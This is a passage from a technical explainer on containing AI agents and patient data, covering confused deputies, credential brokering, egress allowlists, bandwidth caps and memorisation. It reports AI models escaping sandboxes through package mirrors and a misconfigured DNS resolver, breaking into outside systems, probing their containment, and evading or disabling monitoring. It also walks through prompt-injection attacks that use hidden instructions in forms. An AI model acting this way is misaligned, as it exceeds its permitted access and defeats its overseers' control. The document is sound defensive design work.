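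Remote management needs extra care on a dedicated physical machine. Most servers contain a second small computer, the baseboard management controller, which can restart the machine or reinstall its software even when the main processor is off. A guest virtual machine normally has no direct connection to this controller, but on a machine without a hypervisor, root can often send it commands through the motherboard. A dedicated machine can therefore give its tenant more control over the hardware, even though it shares the least code of any form of isolation.

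Even without any of these mistakes, guest root gives an attacker more direct access to the VM's virtual devices. An ordinary process reaches them through the guest's kernel, which normally writes well-formed requests. A process with root can usually load its own kernel code and write malformed requests, like those that triggered the fault in Firecracker's random-number device. An agent that doesn't need root should run without it, but the VM boundary should hold even if the agent gets root.

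*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes restrictions that correspond to several rows of the table. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, VMs separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own broad rights to do something for a caller who lacks the right to do it. Suppose an office's printing service can read every document on the file server because it prints for everyone. A trainee can't open the plan for her own surprise party, so she asks the service to print it. The service confirms that its own account may read the file and prints it. She gets the plan without stealing a password or breaking any software.

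One remedy is for the service to check the trainee's rights instead of its own, which works if it can reliably tell who is asking. Alternatively, the trainee's computer can send a permission for one file with the request. The service then uses that permission and needs no general access to the file server, so it has no wider rights for a caller to misuse.

Enclaves contain many such services, including ones that collect logs, check identities, download software packages or make backups. Each accepts requests from guests and has rights that the guests lack. An ordinary software flaw in one of these services can have the same effect as a confused deputy, because a guest that takes over the service gets its rights. OpenAI reported that its models did something similar during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, when they exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and gained internet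 access.

OpenAI later cut many of these connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company then had AI agents attack its own training environments, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service. An enclave's builder should therefore treat every shared service as part of the boundary, including those that seem routine.

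The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) faced the problem with the software that manages Alps, its main supercomputer. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research institute and tenant of the centre, needed to configure and restart its own part of Alps. *HPC IaaS on Alps* (2025) explains that CSCS could not give the institute access to the management software because actions there can affect the whole system. CSCS built Manta, a narrower interface that covers tasks such as configuration and power control and checks each user's role. Manta is itself a deputy, because it passes tenants' requests to software with much wider effects. If it checked whether a user could restart machines but not which ones, one tenant could switch off another's.

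### Keeping secrets out of the guest

An agent needs credentials to read records or send messages, but anyone with root in the guest can read any credential stored there. The usual solution is credential brokering, in which a program outside the guest holds the credentials and adds them to requests it has approved.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, works this way:

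1. The user gives a control program, the gateway, a policy and the credentials the agent may use.
2. The gateway starts a supervisor for the agent. The agent receives only placeholders, which look like credentials but give no access to anything.
3. When the agent tries to open a connection, a helper process in the sandbox intercepts the attempt and passes it to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor compares the request with the policy. For some types of traffic, it can allow reading and block writing through the same service.
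5. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real credential and sends it on.

If the agent copies its placeholder to a public website, nobody there can use it. But the real credential could still leak if a badly designed service repeats the request's headers, including the credential, in its reply to the agent.

The supervisor's location matters as much as its checks, because an agent that takes over a workload could also threaten a supervisor running inside it. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* placed the supervisor inside every sandbox workload, but NVIDIA now describes it as running outside. OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy grants more than an operator intended. If it does, the prover gives an example of a forbidden action the policy would allow. The prover can show that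 a policy doesn't allow the agent to delete records, for example, but not whether the agent will read the right ones.

Replacing placeholders also fails if the agent can obtain a credential from somewhere else. In the Cowork case, the agent uploaded files with an access key the attacker had supplied. A supervisor that only replaced placeholders would have found none in that request and might have let it through. A stricter supervisor could have replaced any credential in the request with the user's own, so the files would have gone to the user's account.

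The credential should also permit as little as possible for as short a time as possible. Suppose the hospital has 200,000 patients and the supervisor holds a permanent key to all their records. An agent following hidden instructions could request every record without seeing the key. If the supervisor holds a token that covers one patient and expires after 15 minutes, it can't fetch any other patient's records. But this protection disappears if the agent can get a new token for any patient it names, because it could then request all 200,000. The service that issues tokens should do so only in response to something the agent can't forge, such as a doctor opening a particular patient's file.

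An account with standing privileges, whether it belongs to a person or a service, keeps its administrative rights even when they aren't in use. The alternative is to grant the rights for one task and withdraw them afterwards, so that someone who steals the password at another time doesn't get administrative rights with it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI lists reducing standing privileges and removing shared services that might be vulnerable among the changes it made after the July incident.

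### Limits on the people who run the machine

Even honest administrators are a risk to confidentiality, because an intruder can steal their passwords. *A Secure Workflow for Shared HPC Systems* points out that strict rules about who may use a data centre don't solve this, since the centre's administrators "basically have full access" to the data.

The simplest approach is to leave the shell out of production machines. The image contains no login program, so an administrator who wants to change something has to build a new image, which other people can review. In a confidential VM, the hospital can enforce this by accepting only the measurement of an image without a login program. But engineers then can't log in to investigate a fault. They have to work from logs planned in advance, and those logs must not contain patient data.

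Another measure is to require two people to approve a sensitive action. Suppose 20 administrators each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of their account, independently of one another. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that an intruder gains the right to take the action in a given year is about 18%. If two must agree, the intruder needs at least two accounts, and the chance falls to about 1.7%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because several colleagues may fall for the same fraudulent email, and a busy approver may accept requests without reading them.

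If the discharge system fails at three in the morning, an administrator may need access without waiting for normal approval. Operators can provide an emergency account whose use immediately alerts other staff and starts a record for later review. The record has to go to a separate system because an administrator with full rights on the failed machine could edit anything stored on it. With a confidential VM, the image has to include emergency access from the start because the operator can't add it during an emergency. This gives the hospital a chance to see it and object before releasing any keys.

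These measures still depend on the operator following its own rules. The data owner can keep final control over access by holding the encryption keys. *Confidential computing*, by the cloud provider PHOENIQS, describes a system in development in which administrators run the platform, but a verification service releases secrets only if the attestation evidence meets a set policy. As with any key server, the administrators must not be able to change that policy.

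A data owner can also keep control of what leaves a system that someone else runs. *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (2021) describes a Dutch system that lets researchers analyse population data from the national statistics office, CBS, on a shared supercomputer. Each project has its own virtual environment and section of the network, and researchers can't copy and paste out of the environment. The supercomputing centre runs the machines, but CBS staff check all results for disclosure risks before release. These controls protect CBS from careless researchers, but they don't hide the data from the centre's administrators.

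### The Swiss design for patient data

CSCS plans to combine customer-held keys with a clear division of administrative rights. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes a "Trusted Computing Environment" for medical research with records that still identify patients. The paper lists it under ongoing and future work, so it is a design without published test results.

CSCS would supply only computers, storage and network connections. The hospital or university using them would install and run everything else, including user accounts, the job scheduler and the model server. Each environment would be a separate cluster on its own virtual network, with rules that block connections to other tenants and to the centre's shared services. Only the institution would hold the keys to its encrypted disks, and all traffic entering or leaving the cluster would be encrypted.

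CSCS already divides the work similarly with the Paul Scherrer Institute. Russo (2025) reports that the centre runs the infrastructure, while the institute manages the network, storage and user operations on its own platform, which serves about 90 research groups. The medical design goes further by adding encryption keys that the centre doesn't have.

The separate keys matter because tenants on Alps share a management system. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the boundary between platforms as logical rather than physical. Staff move a computer from one platform to another by changing a label and triggering a reconfiguration. A mistaken or malicious change could therefore put a machine on the wrong platform. If that gave another tenant access to a hospital's encrypted disk, the tenant still couldn't read it without the hospital's key.

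The design's main weakness is in protecting data in use. Conciatore and colleagues require that CSCS have no access to data "at rest or in transit", meaning on disks or on the network, but this doesn't cover records in memory, which are unencrypted while a program uses them. The centre also controls how its computers start, so a dishonest administrator could in principle supply altered start-up software that copies the disk key when the hospital unlocks its data. Conciatore and colleagues say that CSCS would have no visibility into the sensitive work. To support that claim against a dishonest administrator, the centre would need confidential VMs or an equivalent, with attestation before the hospital releases its keys.

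The division of rights also moves a lot of work to the hospital, which needs staff who can run a cluster, manage accounts and install security updates. CSCS intends to share the tested configurations it uses itself. This would save effort, but a flaw in a shared configuration could affect every institution that adopted it, and a hospital that doesn't trust the centre would have to inspect the files before using them.

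### Airlock: a second confidential VM for the supervisor

The supervisor that holds an agent's credentials needs protection from both the agent and the host. If it runs on the host, the host's administrators can read the credentials. If it shares a confidential VM with the agent, the host can't read them, but an agent that takes over the VM's kernel also controls the supervisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposes putting the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential VMs on the same machine. The system is unrelated to the airlock for research results in Britain's data environments.

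The agent's VM has no usable network card or disk of its own. When the agent opens a connection, OpenShell's helper process sends the request to the second VM, which Abdollahi and colleagues call the Airlock VM. The supervisor there checks the destination and the type of request, inserts any credential, and makes the connection through the Airlock VM's network card. File requests also go to the Airlock VM, which holds the agent's whole file system as a directory. A policy engine there allows or refuses each request according to a list of readable and writable paths.

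In an ordinary VM, the host carries these requests, so it could read or alter them. Airlock uses Arm's confidential VM technology and adds functions to its trusted firmware. The firmware sets aside memory that only the two VMs can reach, prevents the agent's VM from sharing memory with the host, and delivers signals between the VMs without involving the host. These rules appear in the attestation report, and neither VM can change them after the firmware has accepted them.

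In their threat model, Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may be malicious from the start and may take control of its VM's kernel, and that the host may be helping it. They trust the hardware, the firmware and everything in the Airlock VM, including a complete Linux kernel. That is a lot of code to trust, but the agent can reach it only through two devices. They also assume that the user has written a sensible policy.

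| What the attacker controls | What still holds | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's VM, including its kernel | File and network policy, secrecy of the credentials, the log | Make any request the policy allows |
| The host as well | The same, plus the secrecy of traffic between the VMs | Delay or stop both VMs |
| The Airlock VM | Log entries already stored outside the machine | Ignore the policy, take the credentials, write false new entries |

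The guarantees don't cover physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent, or misuse of services the agent is permitted to use. They also don't cover every hidden channel. For example, an agent working with a dishonest host could encode data in the timing of certain operations. The two VMs don't protect stored files from a host that restores an old copy of the disk, so Abdollahi and colleagues tested a separate encrypted file system.

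The log addresses the risk that agents will disable monitoring or alter records, as some have in real incidents. The Airlock VM sends its entries to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so a missing entry leaves a visible break. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its entry is safely stored, because nobody can take back data that has left. File requests don't wait, so an intruder who took over the Airlock VM could erase the record of the last few seconds of file activity. The system adds an entry every ten seconds even if nothing has happened, so an investigator can tell an inactive agent from a broken log.

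For the hospital, the log needs protection too, because it records which files the agent opened, and a file name may contain a patient's name. The hospital would have to use file names that don't identify patients or accept that some identifying details leave the machine.

### What Airlock costs

Arm processors with the necessary hardware weren't commercially available when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests, so they measured speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small development board, and imitated the protection in software. They describe the results as a best-effort approximation.

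| Measurement | Compared with | Without Airlock | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from one VM to another and back | Two VMs that signal through the host | 38.5 microseconds | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and reply | Two programs in one VM | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and reply | Two programs in one VM | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
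| Socket throughput | Two programs in one VM | – | 51–70% lower |
| Small writes, each forced to disk | Direct use of the disk | – | 35% lower throughput |
| Complete agent task | OpenShell in one VM | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |

The two headline results have different baselines. Signals were about four times faster than with another way of connecting two VMs, which shows that keeping the host out of the path saves time. Throughput was less than half that of programs sharing a VM, which have no such boundary to cross. Even so, the slowest transfer ran at 4.1 gigabits per second, far more than a discharge letter needs.

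Ordinary file reads and writes lost at most 14% of their performance, within the limit of 15% given in the paper's summary. Writes that a program forces to disk immediately exceeded that limit. They also took 2.5 times as long to complete, which would matter for a database.

An agent called OpenClaw ran 12 complete tasks, six times each. Local processing took 33% longer with Airlock than without it, but the tasks took only 7% longer on average because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. With the outside log on, the average rose to 95.0 seconds, about 11% more than without Airlock. Most of that extra time came from the wait before each new connection, which averaged 259 milliseconds. Small differences in total time may be due to chance, since the number of steps varied from run to run and tasks that mainly used the disk were 4% faster. Abdollahi and colleagues didn't check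 whether the agent's answers were correct.

In these tests, the model ran on OpenAI's servers, and the agent sent it everything the model needed to read. A hospital that wanted to keep its records in the enclave would need a third protected environment, with a GPU, to run the model. It also couldn't install Airlock on the AMD or Intel machines it can rent today. Versions for those processors are future work and would need the manufacturers' cooperation.

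### A permitted request with a bad purpose

Suppose the hospital runs its agent under Airlock and lets it send letters to other clinics through a secure messaging service. A patient's form contains hidden instructions to send another patient's history to a clinic where the attacker works. The agent opens the history, which the file policy allows because the agent needs records to write letters. It then asks to send a message containing the history to that clinic. The messaging service is an approved destination and sending is an approved action, so the supervisor adds the hospital's credential and forwards the message.

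All of Airlock's guarantees have held. The agent never saw the credential, the host never saw the traffic, and the log correctly shows that the agent opened a file and contacted the messaging service. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't establish the intent behind an action the policy permits. The supervisor has become a confused deputy, because the attacker had no right to send messages as the hospital but reached a program that did.

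The remedies for the printing service also partly work here. When a doctor asks for a letter, the hospital's system could issue a token that permits one message about that patient to one named clinic. The supervisor would then block access to the other patient's history and any message to the attacker's clinic. It would have to track which patient each file belongs to and parse the messaging service's format, which takes much more programming than checking a destination.

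Even with a narrow token, the agent chooses the content of the permitted letter. If the hidden instructions lead it to include the patient's psychiatric history in a letter about a broken wrist, the supervisor would still forward the letter, because the patient, the clinic and the action all match the token. A doctor who read the letter first might notice the problem.

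## Network access and egress limits

An access token for one letter limits what the hospital's agent can do with a messaging service, while a network rule determines whether the agent can reach the service at all. Network rules control egress, which is any flow of data out of the enclave. They help protect outside systems from the software inside and help keep the records from leaving, but they don't hide anything from the host, which carries the traffic.

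### Five terms for a restricted network

Engineers describe restricted networks with five terms, often loosely, and an enclave that fits one of them may not fit another.

A guest has no network if the hypervisor gives it no network device, physical or virtual. A root user in the guest can't add one, because the hypervisor controls which devices the guest has. The guest still exchanges data with the host through its virtual disks and through whatever channel delivers tasks and collects results.

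"Air-gapped" describes a whole installation that has no cable or radio link to any outside network. The machines inside may communicate freely with one another. Data enters or leaves only when a person carries it, for example on a disk.

"Offline" is the vaguest of the five terms. It usually means that software can't reach the live internet, but the software may still use stored web pages or internal services with their own outside connections. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* uses the word for a setting that limits searches to cached or indexed pages, although the user still reaches ChatGPT over the internet.

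Under default deny, a firewall (a filter for network traffic) blocks every connection that no rule permits. The rules may permit many connections or only a few. An allowlist lists the permitted destinations, and sometimes the permitted requests. It is normally used with default deny, because it restricts nothing if the firewall also lets unlisted traffic through.

| Term | Connections between machines inside | Connections to the live internet | How data can still leave |
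|---|---|---|---|
| No network | None for that guest | None | Disks, results, and files that other programs use later |
| Air-gapped | Usually unrestricted | None | Disks and printouts that people carry out |
| Offline | Usually some | None directly | Any internal service with an outside connection |
| Default deny | Those the rules permit | Those the rules permit | Every permitted connection |
| Allowlisted | Those on the list | Those on the list | Every listed destination, and anywhere it passes data on |

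The hospital can fine-tune its model without a network connection if staff carry the data in and out on disks. The agent needs standing connections, so its strictest workable limit is to block every connection that isn't on a short allowlist.

A guest with no network access can still affect systems outside it. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that commands run by Codex, the company's coding agent, have no network access by default. This blocks direct uploads but also stops the commands from downloading software they need. However, Codex works in a folder it shares with the user, and it could put malicious code in a package there. If the user's editor later ran that package, the code would run outside the sandbox.

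### Where the rule has to run

Guest root can turn off a firewall inside the guest, so network limits have to be enforced at a point that traffic must pass through and the guest can't change. That could be the host's end of the virtual network card, a network switch, or a gateway at the edge of the cluster. A gateway can't stop two guests on one host from contacting each other, because their messages never reach it. A rule on the host can block those messages, but it fails if an intruder escapes from the guest and takes over the host.

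OpenAI now uses one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set for the wider cluster, according to its technical report on the July 2026 incident. The report also describes added measures to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

Telling a model where it may go is a poor substitute for limiting its network access. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, authorised agents to attack only a simulated network but gave them open internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulation. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models reached the public internet during evaluations and gained unauthorised access to real organisations.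 In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout writes that configuration errors had in some cases left a route open while the models had been told they were in a simulation. A model that believed this would have had little reason to limit its actions.

An operator could instead ask a person to approve each new connection. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. A fixed list of permitted connections doesn't depend on someone's attention to each request, but somebody has to keep the list short.

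Rules that permit only downloads can also let data out. To download a page, the guest has to send a request, and it sets the text of the address in that request. Whoever runs the server can read that text. A data diode, which physically carries signals in only one direction, prevents replies, but ordinary web connections can't work through one because they need traffic both ways.

### Supporting services as network access

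The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use to find one another. A guest sends the name to a server called a resolver, which forwards the query to other servers if it doesn't have the answer. The last of these servers belongs to the name's owner or a company acting for the owner. The owner can therefore receive text from the guest and choose what comes back, even if the firewall blocks every direct connection between them. A safer resolver answers only for approved names. The hospital's agent may need only three or four names, so the hospital could store their addresses in the VM and provide no resolver.

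A package mirror holds copies of public software so that guests can install it without internet access. Some mirrors fetch missing packages from the internet on request, which gives guests indirect access to the internet. If staff fill the mirror in advance, it needs no outside connection while guests are using it, but it will lack any package the staff didn't foresee. If a mirror accepts files from guests, those that should be separate can use it to leave messages for one another.

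Logging sends text out of the enclave, and the guest influences what that text contains. If the hospital's log server belongs to an outside monitoring company, every log line leaves the hospital's control, and some lines may contain patients' names. Blocking replies from the log server protects the guest from commands but doesn't stop the names from leaving.

An enclave can reach whatever its permitted services can reach. To find the limit, an engineer lists the services the enclave may contact, adds everything those services may contact, and repeats the step until nothing new appears. Suppose a hospital lets its enclave contact a record database, a log server and a mirror that fetches packages from any address. The allowlist has only three entries, but the enclave can reach the whole internet through the mirror.

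This method gives an upper limit on what a guest can reach. A package mirror that works as designed passes on only requests for packages, and some services may be simple enough to trust to work as designed. But a guest could reach everything within that limit if it finds a flaw in the service, as OpenAI's testing agents did in almost every case. Removing a service's own internet connection usually helps more than adding a rule to one guest, because it reduces what every guest that uses the service can reach.

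### Two failures at OpenAI

OpenAI first restricted internet access to stop rivals and spies from taking model weights, before its models themselves became the main worry. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* (July 2025), based on *Financial Times* reporting, describes a policy of keeping internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval for internet access.

A year later, the models themselves got out through an approved service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the company's training and evaluation environments had no internet access but could install software from an internal package service, which was connected to the internet so that it could download packages. Agents reached the internet through this service and went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

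An agent first gained unintended internet access through the package service on 26 May. An internal team noticed some disallowed access around that time, but the leaders who handled the service's failure in early July didn't know what it meant. Staff rebuilt the service and tightened its access controls, but it still had its outside connection, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access through the rebuilt version.

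After the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. Its requirements of 18 August included a network design in which compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to gain internet access. OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later, described stricter limits. Outbound traffic could go only to approved destinations. High-risk workloads could not have internet access, either directly or through another system, and could use only a service that supplies cached web content.

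On 20 September, a research model found a transitive route that these rules should have closed. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the model was asked to identify the author of a blog post from clues, but its search tool returned nothing useful. The environment's name resolver was misconfigured and forwarded queries to the outside, and the model used it to question a public chatbot. It sent at least 20 questions, including one asking for the capital of France, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

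The questions appear to have done little harm, but the response was more worrying. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes of receiving it. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but someone had to stop it by hand about two and a half hours later. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and limited name resolution to approved domains and record types. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and dropped the model involved. Reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident.

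OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. The system would have greatly shortened the September delay. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide whether to intervene.

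### A stored copy of the web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, reports that the company's frontier models no longer have live internet access during training or most evaluations. The restriction applies to models in development, which may not yet have completed their safety training. Customers' agents still browse the live web.

OpenAI collects, stores and indexes web pages in advance. A model's searches run on this index, and when it follows a link, it gets the stored page. No request reaches the real website, so the model can't damage it or leave anything there. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), models keep their browsers, tools for operating a computer and coding environments, but may communicate only with approved agents.

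Several barriers surround this stored copy of the web. Model-written code runs in restricted containers inside lightweight VMs. Traffic filters, separate network segments, identity controls and automatic stops provide further protection outside the VMs. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's aim that the boundary should hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

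The arrangement is loosely offline but not air-gapped, because running and monitoring experiments still requires some outside connections. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now. OpenAI's later statement that its perimeters cut the entire cluster off from the internet therefore seems too strong, unless it refers only to the models' own traffic.

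OpenAI's claim about its tests is more careful. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, it says its testing agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would notice, could still exist. Containment therefore depends partly on stopping a detected attempt in time, which did not happen in September.

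A stored web will always have gaps. OpenAI warns users of its offline search product that pages may be missing, incomplete or out of date. In training, gaps may also affect containment. OpenAI found that the models involved in the July incident had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings during training, particularly when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Some of that probing earned a reward, which made it more likely to happen again. The September model also looked for another route after a disappointing search. If the stored web often lacks the answer, training could end up rewarding the model for probing the limits of its containment. OpenAI therefore has a safety reason, as well as a practical one, to keep the collection complete and remove tasks that it can't support.

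The cache could also let data leave the enclave if it can fetch live pages. The August rules let some lower-risk research workloads use the caching service for live fetching, with approval in each case. A service that allows live fetching for only some workloads has to identify each one reliably, or it becomes another confused deputy. It would be safer to run two separate services and give the one for high-risk models no outside connection.

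### The dispute over cost

Before OpenAI's announcement, people who knew its systems had argued that cutting models off from the internet was harder than it sounded. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained on X that nearly every post drew five to ten comments telling the company to just disconnect its models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) summarises the engineer's reply that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. A list of permitted connections may therefore be out of date within days.

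Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Fortune* that air-gapping AI data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

Models also learn some skills from the internet. A model can use stored pages to learn to search and follow links, but they are probably poor training for using a site that changes in response to each visitor, such as a booking system. OpenAI acknowledges that live access is useful for learning to browse.

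The company wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Its monitoring, which it needs in addition to isolation, was using roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

The engineer's point is the easiest to answer because the same engineer called the problem tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* on the technology site Lowyat.NET. That is a reason to give the work enough staff and time. OpenAI also says that frontier training and most evaluations don't need the live internet, which suggests that many existing connections were there for convenience.

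Adler's argument about Iowa applies to an air gap, which OpenAI didn't build. Its researchers can still work remotely while the models have no live web access. This avoids most of the disadvantage he described, but the researchers' connections remain a possible way in or out, which an air gap would have removed. For skills that depend on live sites, a developer can build imitation websites inside the enclave. The developer can also delay live browsing until the model has finished its safety training, though the model would then start using the real web late and with less practice.

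The argument about acting alone is stronger. A lab that isolates its models slows its own research, while much of the benefit goes to other organisations that its models might otherwise have attacked. Since July, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to a Reuters report that Diario TI cites. A company that considers only its own interests will probably isolate its models less than those organisations would want. This supports common rules or an agreement between labs, but it is a weak reason for any one lab to leave its models connected. Incidents also harm the lab itself, as the September pause showed.

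The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic also recently began restricting internet access for its newest models, and InfoCom puts the start two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. TechCentral.ie describes a narrower change, in which Anthropic disabled live web access for its internal evaluations. These brief second-hand accounts don't make clear whether Anthropic's training runs are now as isolated as OpenAI's.

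### Bandwidth caps

An allowlist limits where data can go, while a bandwidth cap limits how fast it can leave. The shortest time in which a thief can remove something through a capped connection is:

time = size ÷ permitted rate

A terabyte (10¹² bytes) of model weights takes about 28 hours to leave the enclave at 10 megabytes per second, and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. The table compares this with the patient records from earlier examples, which are 10 kilobytes each.

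| What leaves | Size | At 10 MB/s | At 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | About 28 hours | About 116 days |
| The same weights compressed to a quarter | 250 GB | About 7 hours | About 29 days |
| The records of 200,000 patients | 2 GB | 3 minutes 20 seconds | About 5½ hours |
| One patient's record | 10 kB | A thousandth of a second | A tenth of a second |

A cap this low is practical because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, 100 kilobytes per second allows roughly 25,000 tokens per second, or about two billion a day, far more than the hospital's letters would need. The cap is too low for some other legitimate traffic. A developer copying a new model to another data centre can't wait 116 days, so it needs a faster route for approved transfers, and a thief who knows this will try to get a transfer approved.

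The cap also has to apply to the cluster's total outbound traffic. If each of 100 machines may send 100 kilobytes per second, an intruder who controls them all can send 10 megabytes per second, and a transfer that would take one machine 116 days takes 28 hours. The gateway at the edge of the cluster is the natural place to measure the total.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced what it called preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth, as part of stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model. It reasoned that weights are so large that stealing them requires an unusual amount of traffic, which security systems can detect and block. OpenAI's August measures also include volumetric detection, which raises an alarm when the amount of data on an approved connection looks abnormal. A cap and an alarm work best together, because the 116 days that the cap gives defenders are of little use if nobody looks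 at the traffic in that time.

Neither gives a patient much protection. Suppose the hospital's monitors are as quick as OpenAI's were in September and detect a leak after 15 minutes. At 100 kilobytes per second, 90 megabytes, or 9,000 records, would have left by then. The hospital could lower the cap to about one byte every nine seconds, so that one record took a day to leave, but a 700-word discharge letter of roughly 4.5 kilobytes would then take almost 11 hours to send. A cap can't block records and still let letters through, because the two are about the same size.

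A limit on records works better here than a limit on bytes. The database could limit each agent session to ten patients' files an hour, which would be enough for most clinics. An agent that followed hidden instructions could then leak at most ten records an hour, compared with 36,000 under the 100-kilobyte cap. The database has to count the files because the gateway handles only encrypted traffic, which doesn't show how many patients are involved.

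## Leakage through permitted outputs and trained weights

A limit of ten patients' files an hour caps how many records the hospital's agent can read, but the enclave must still release some of what the agent writes to be useful. Network rules can't distinguish a letter that a doctor needs from one that exposes a patient, so keeping sensitive data out of permitted outputs requires controls on their content or on the information available to the model when it wrote them.

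The hospital's enclave releases answers, research results and possibly model weights. Doctors and clinics receive too many answers for anyone to read each one first, though the hospital can log them and cut off a user. Researchers studying the records occasionally ask to export a table or graph, which a person can inspect. The fine-tuned weights might leave only once, if another hospital wants the model, but nobody can take them back. Whoever holds them can query the model on a private machine with no log or hourly limit.

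### Answers to users

*Contextual Candour* (2026) describes a way of training models to match the detail of an answer to the user's authorisation, instead of simply answering or refusing. Asked why a patient is coming in, such a model might tell a doctor "methadone review" and a receptionist "follow-up, 20 minutes". On business and clinical tests, the method substantially reduced leaks while keeping answers correct and useful. However, other language models scored the results, and the test data were synthetic or adapted.

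This method also relies on the model to enforce the limit, and hidden instructions may override it. It is safer for the database to give a receptionist's session only appointment times, because the model then can't look up a diagnosis. But that restriction doesn't cover anything the model learned during fine-tuning, because the same weights are used for every user.

### What a fine-tuned model remembers

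A model has memorised part of its training data if it can reproduce that part. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured this in two 8-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned the models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and deliberately left in the identifying details. They then gave each model part of a training record and checked whether its output repeated 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

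With 50 tokens of the record as a prompt, neither model produced a match before fine-tuning, and 2.3% and 4.6% of outputs matched afterwards. With 500 tokens, the match rates rose from 7.2% and 8.8% to 28.2% and 30.5%. The matches before fine-tuning were probably stock medical phrases, so the increase of 21 to 22 percentage points is a better measure of what fine-tuning added. Most outsiders don't have 500 tokens of somebody's record, but a relative or a former employee might know enough to write a plausible opening.

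In 10,000 outputs from one of the models, Li and colleagues confirmed 3,192 identifying details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This is not a count of exposed patients, because one output can contain several details and some names may belong to staff. In 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the originals, reviewers found 30 identifiers that the automatic detector had missed and 98 other sensitive details, including 19 mentions of drug, alcohol or similar problems. Removing names before fine-tuning would help, but it would leave many of these details in place.

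Stopping the training early reduces memorisation but doesn't prevent it. In one model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. From the seventh pass to the tenth, accuracy fell and the share of memorised outputs rose from 7.5% to 11.6%. The hospital should avoid those last three passes, but it can't get the full benefit of fine-tuning without some memorisation.

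### Finding out who was in the data

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It can reveal a diagnosis without extracting any text. If the hospital fine-tuned a model only on records from its HIV clinic, showing that a man's record was in the training data would reveal that he attended the clinic.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, which tends to be lower for text the model was trained on. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on Llemr, a model fine-tuned on de-identified hospital records. The study compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Llemr's training data with 10,000 from outside that data. The average loss was 1.96 for the training pairs and 2.22 for the others, but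 the losses in the two groups overlapped so much that the attack was only slightly better than guessing.

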